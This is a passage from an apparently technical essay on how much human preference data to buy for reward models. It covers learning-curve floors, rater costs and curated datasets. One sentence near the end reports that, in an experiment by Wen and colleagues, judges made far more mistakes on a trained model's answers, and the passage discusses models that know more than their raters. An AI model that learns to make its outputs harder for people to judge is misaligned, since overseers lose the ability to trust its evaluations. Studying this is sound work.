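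These recommendations differ partly because the tests measure different things. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends adding items if the test only measures whether a model matches the majority's verdict, and adding raters per item if it measures whether a model reflects the range of opinion. A 51/49 vote and a 95/5 vote have the same majority, but three raters per item are too few to tell them apart.

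The figure of 1,000 ratings may also be too low when the same people rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, compared a simulated model that matched human raters with a copy in which they had randomly changed 30% of the responses. On a dataset of toxic comments, 500 ratings seemed enough to tell the two apart by accuracy. When they accounted for the same people having rated comments in batches of 20, they needed 2,500. A smaller difference between the models would take more ratings to detect. The best number of raters per item ranged from 1 to 100 across datasets and measures, so a team should run a simulation on its own pilot data.

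### More work from the same people

A team can also collect more comparisons by hiring new raters or by giving its current raters more work. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, show why the difference matters. They prove a limit on how far a reward model's average loss on its training data can be from its average loss across the whole population. For a large number of raters m, each of whom makes n comparisons, this limit is roughly proportional to

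√((W/n + V)/m)

W is how much the loss varies between one rater's comparisons, and V is how much the average loss varies between raters. As the number of comparisons per rater, n, grows, W/n approaches zero but V/m remains, where m is the number of raters. Some error therefore remains even if the same people do unlimited comparisons. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when every comparison comes from a different randomly chosen person.

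That is rarely practical, because recruiting and training raters costs money. If each new rater costs H and each comparison costs c, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to have every rater make √(HW/(cV)) comparisons. For example, if a new rater costs $100, a comparison costs $1 and W is nine times V, the best number is 30 comparisons per rater.

The theorem measures how well the raters represent a population, and says nothing about whether that population is right.

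### Fitting a learning curve

For each subset of N comparisons, the team trains a reward model and measures how often it prefers the worse answer on the reference items. It then fits

error = floor + A/N^B

where A sets the amount of error that more data can remove and B sets how quickly it shrinks. In an invented example, the floor is 0.20, A is 3 and B is 0.5. Most of the pool is wrong on 20% of the items, and the reward model gradually learns to predict the pool's majority:

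| Comparisons | Error on reference items | Disagreement with the pool's majority |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23.0% | 5.0% |
| 100,000 | 20.9% | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 20.3% | 0.5% |
| No limit | 20.0% | 0% |

The last column shows the results the team would get by testing on held-out answers from its own pool, as developers often do. It assumes that the reward model disagrees with the majority equally often when the majority is right and when it is wrong. If the model disagrees on a fraction d of items, its true error is 0.2(1 − d) + 0.8d, or 0.2 + 0.6d.

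The last 900,000 comparisons lower the error by only about 0.65 percentage points, although they seem to remove about two-thirds of the remaining errors when measured against the pool's own answers. The curve in the last column has no floor because it measures agreement with the pool, including its biases. A team that saw only this curve could keep buying comparisons indefinitely.

Testing on individual votes instead of majorities doesn't solve the problem. If votes on every item split 60/40, even a model that predicts every majority correctly will disagree with 40% of the votes. The error curve then levels off at 40% only because the raters are divided.

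A team should draw its subsets the same way it plans to expand. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. To create smaller training sets, the researchers put the annotators in random order and added each person's work in turn until they reached the target size. This simulates hiring more people, whereas adding a random part of everyone's work simulates giving current raters more to do. Each comparison in the dataset also has two ratings by specialists and two by ordinary crowdworkers. With data like this, a team could fit a separate curve for each group and see whether the specialists' curve levels off at a lower error.

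### How uncertain the floor is

Three subset sizes are enough to solve for the three unknowns. If each subset is the same multiple of the one before, and the errors are e₁, e₂ and e₃, then

floor = (e₁e₃ − e₂²)/(e₁ + e₃ − 2e₂)

In the example, reward models trained on 900, 3,600 and 14,400 comparisons would have errors of 30%, 25% and 22.5%, and the team would correctly estimate the floor at 20%. But if chance moved the last measurement to 21.5%, the estimate would be about 13%, and if it moved to 23.5%, the estimate would be about 23%. Measurements are often off by a point even with 1,700 reference items. The team should use more than three sizes, train several models at each size, and test them all on the same items, so that an unusually hard set of items affects every result rather than only some.

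*How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) warns that small errors in extrapolating accuracy can cause large errors in the amount of data a team orders. In the invented example, where the error floor is 20%, reaching an error of 21% would take 90,000 comparisons. If the floor were 20.5%, it would take 360,000, and if it were 21%, no amount would be enough.

The formula for the curve may also be wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and found that a formula based on √(log N) fitted the results well for reward models of three sizes. On such a curve, performance improves more and more slowly but never reaches a ceiling. A large reward model supplied the preferences in that experiment, so there were no human raters with shared mistakes. A team with human raters could fit both formulas and compare their predictions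 for the next batch. The predictions may be close for the next 10,000 comparisons even if they differ for the next million.

Because of this uncertainty, buying data in rounds is safer. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022) treats data collection as a series of purchases. The designer tests the model after each one before deciding how much more to order, aiming to reach a target score at the lowest total cost.

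### When to stop

To compare the two ways of spending money, the team needs the cost of lowering the error by one percentage point. On the fitted curve, the next comparison lowers the error by 100 × A × B/N^(B+1) points. If a comparison costs $1 in the invented example, one point costs N^1.5/150 dollars at the current rate:

| Comparisons so far | Cost of one point from more comparisons |
|---|---|
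| 10,000 | about $6,700 |
| 27,000 | about $30,000 |
| 100,000 | about $211,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about $6.7 million |

Suppose the team could halve the error floor, from 20% to 10%, by spending $300,000 on specialists and better questions. That is $30,000 per percentage point. The team should stop buying ordinary comparisons at about 27,000, when its error is 21.8%, because beyond that they cost more than $30,000 per point. The last 900,000 comparisons in the earlier table would cost three times as much as halving the floor and reduce the error by about a fifteenth as much.

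The cost of lowering the error floor, meaning the error that more feedback from the same raters can't remove, is harder to estimate than the price of a comparison. To help estimate it, the team could have specialists who didn't write the reference answers judge a few hundred reference items, then check how many of the current raters' mistakes they avoid. The estimate should also include the cost of correcting the comparisons the team already has, because a reward model trained on both old and new ones will still learn some of the old bias.

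A team can also stop collecting feedback altogether. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) explains that, given a price for each label and each error, a team can extrapolate a learning curve to find the point where more labels are no longer worth their cost. In this example, if one point of error costs the developer only $20,000, neither more ordinary comparisons nor a $300,000 programme to improve the raters would be worthwhile after about 21,000 comparisons.

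### Curated data and larger raw datasets

The best evidence that reducing the error that more data can't remove can be worth more than adding data comes from Liu and colleagues' Skywork reward models. They gathered comparisons from more than 40 public sources. People carefully checked a small part of the data, AI models judged more of it using the human-checked examples as a guide, and reward models filtered the rest. To focus the checking on the current reward model's weaknesses, the team looked for comparisons like those it got wrong.

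In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, training on an additional 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the starting reward model. With checked data, performance kept improving as the dataset grew. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on only about 290,000 checked pairs, outscored the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The final 8-billion-parameter model used 26 million checked pairs and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model. Another version, which also trained on discarded pairs with their verdicts reversed, scored 88.6. Reversing the discarded verdicts would not have helped if they had been random, so many were probably wrong in a predictable way.

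A smaller experiment compared several ways of checking the data:

| Information available to the human checkers | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No human checking (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, with notes on how to judge the pair | 72.1 |
| The same, with search engines, AI assistants and other tools | 74.2 |

Simply having another person look at each comparison therefore helped very little. The data from the three groups of checkers initially differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 points could be noise. In a separate test, checking by AI models without human examples added only 0.1 points. This fits the idea that a second opinion is most useful when it draws on information the first one lacked.

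The results don't show how much of the problem came from human raters, because AI models had labelled much of the public data. Raw data can still help, as in the earlier experiment with forum votes, where millions of raw comparisons improved results on questions with definite answers. Liu and colleagues also don't compare the cost of their checking with the cost of buying more comparisons, so a team can't calculate a price per point from their work.

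A team can use the fitted curve to decide when to discard data. In the invented example, discarding 40,000 of 100,000 comparisons raises the removable error from 0.95% to 1.22%, so total error falls only if this lowers the floor by more than about 0.3 percentage points. But the team has to use outside information to choose what to discard, because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, quality checks based on agreement don't remove a bias that raters share.

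### Work that nobody can check

The procedure needs items with known answers, which may not exist for the work developers most want help with. AISI describes this situation when it assumes the model knows more about a task than its raters do. A team can measure the floor on easier items, but accuracy on those may not carry over to the hard ones, an objection Wei Dai raised about debate.

One partial remedy is to test raters on subjects they know little about but other people know well. Crowdworkers who judge answers about pharmacology are like experts who judge a model that knows more than they do, except that a pharmacologist can check the crowdworkers' judgments. The team could also measure the floor at several levels of difficulty. If it rises from 5% on questions that take a specialist one minute to 10% on those that take ten minutes and 20% on those that take a hundred, the team should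 expect a higher floor on even longer tasks. The team can't tell from these figures how much higher, or whether raters will at some point do worse than chance.

Some answers can also be checked later. A prediction comes true or doesn't, and a program keeps working or fails after a month of use. The team can set aside a sample of these items and score the old ratings against the results when they arrive. This is slow, and it doesn't cover mistakes that nobody ever notices.

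Questions of taste need a different kind of reference. The team can compare the pool's votes with those of a larger sample chosen to represent the model's future users. The floor is then the gap between the pool's preferences and the users'. This again takes many raters per item, because the team has to measure how opinions split.

### A floor that varies and moves

An overall floor can hide large differences between types of question. Suppose 90% of prompts are everyday questions with a floor of 16%, and 10% are medical questions with a floor of 56%. The overall floor is 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 56% = 20%, as in the invented example. But on medical questions the pool is worse than chance, so a reward model that starts by guessing will get worse as it learns from more medical comparisons. The overall curve will still fall, because everyday questions outnumber medical ones.

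The remedy is to fit a separate curve for each important type of question and choose a stopping point for each. The team might keep buying ordinary comparisons of everyday answers while sending all the medical ones to specialists. Separate curves need more reference items, but a rough estimate can be enough to find the worst problems. With 100 items per type, the standard error is at most five points, so the team could easily tell a floor of 56% from one of 16%.

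The amount of error that more feedback can't remove also changes as the model changes. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, the judges made many more mistakes on the trained model's answers than on the original model's.

The team can catch such changes by writing new reference items in every round of training, using answers from the latest model, and having the same raters judge a mixture of old and new items. If accuracy falls only on the new items, the model's answers have become harder to judge. If it falls on both, the raters have probably changed, for example through fatigue, new recruits or more use of chatbots. With 200 new items per round and an error rate of around 20%, the standard error of the change between two rounds is four points. A ten-point rise in the error rate would stand out, but a three-point rise would not, and several small rises could add up before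 the team noticed.
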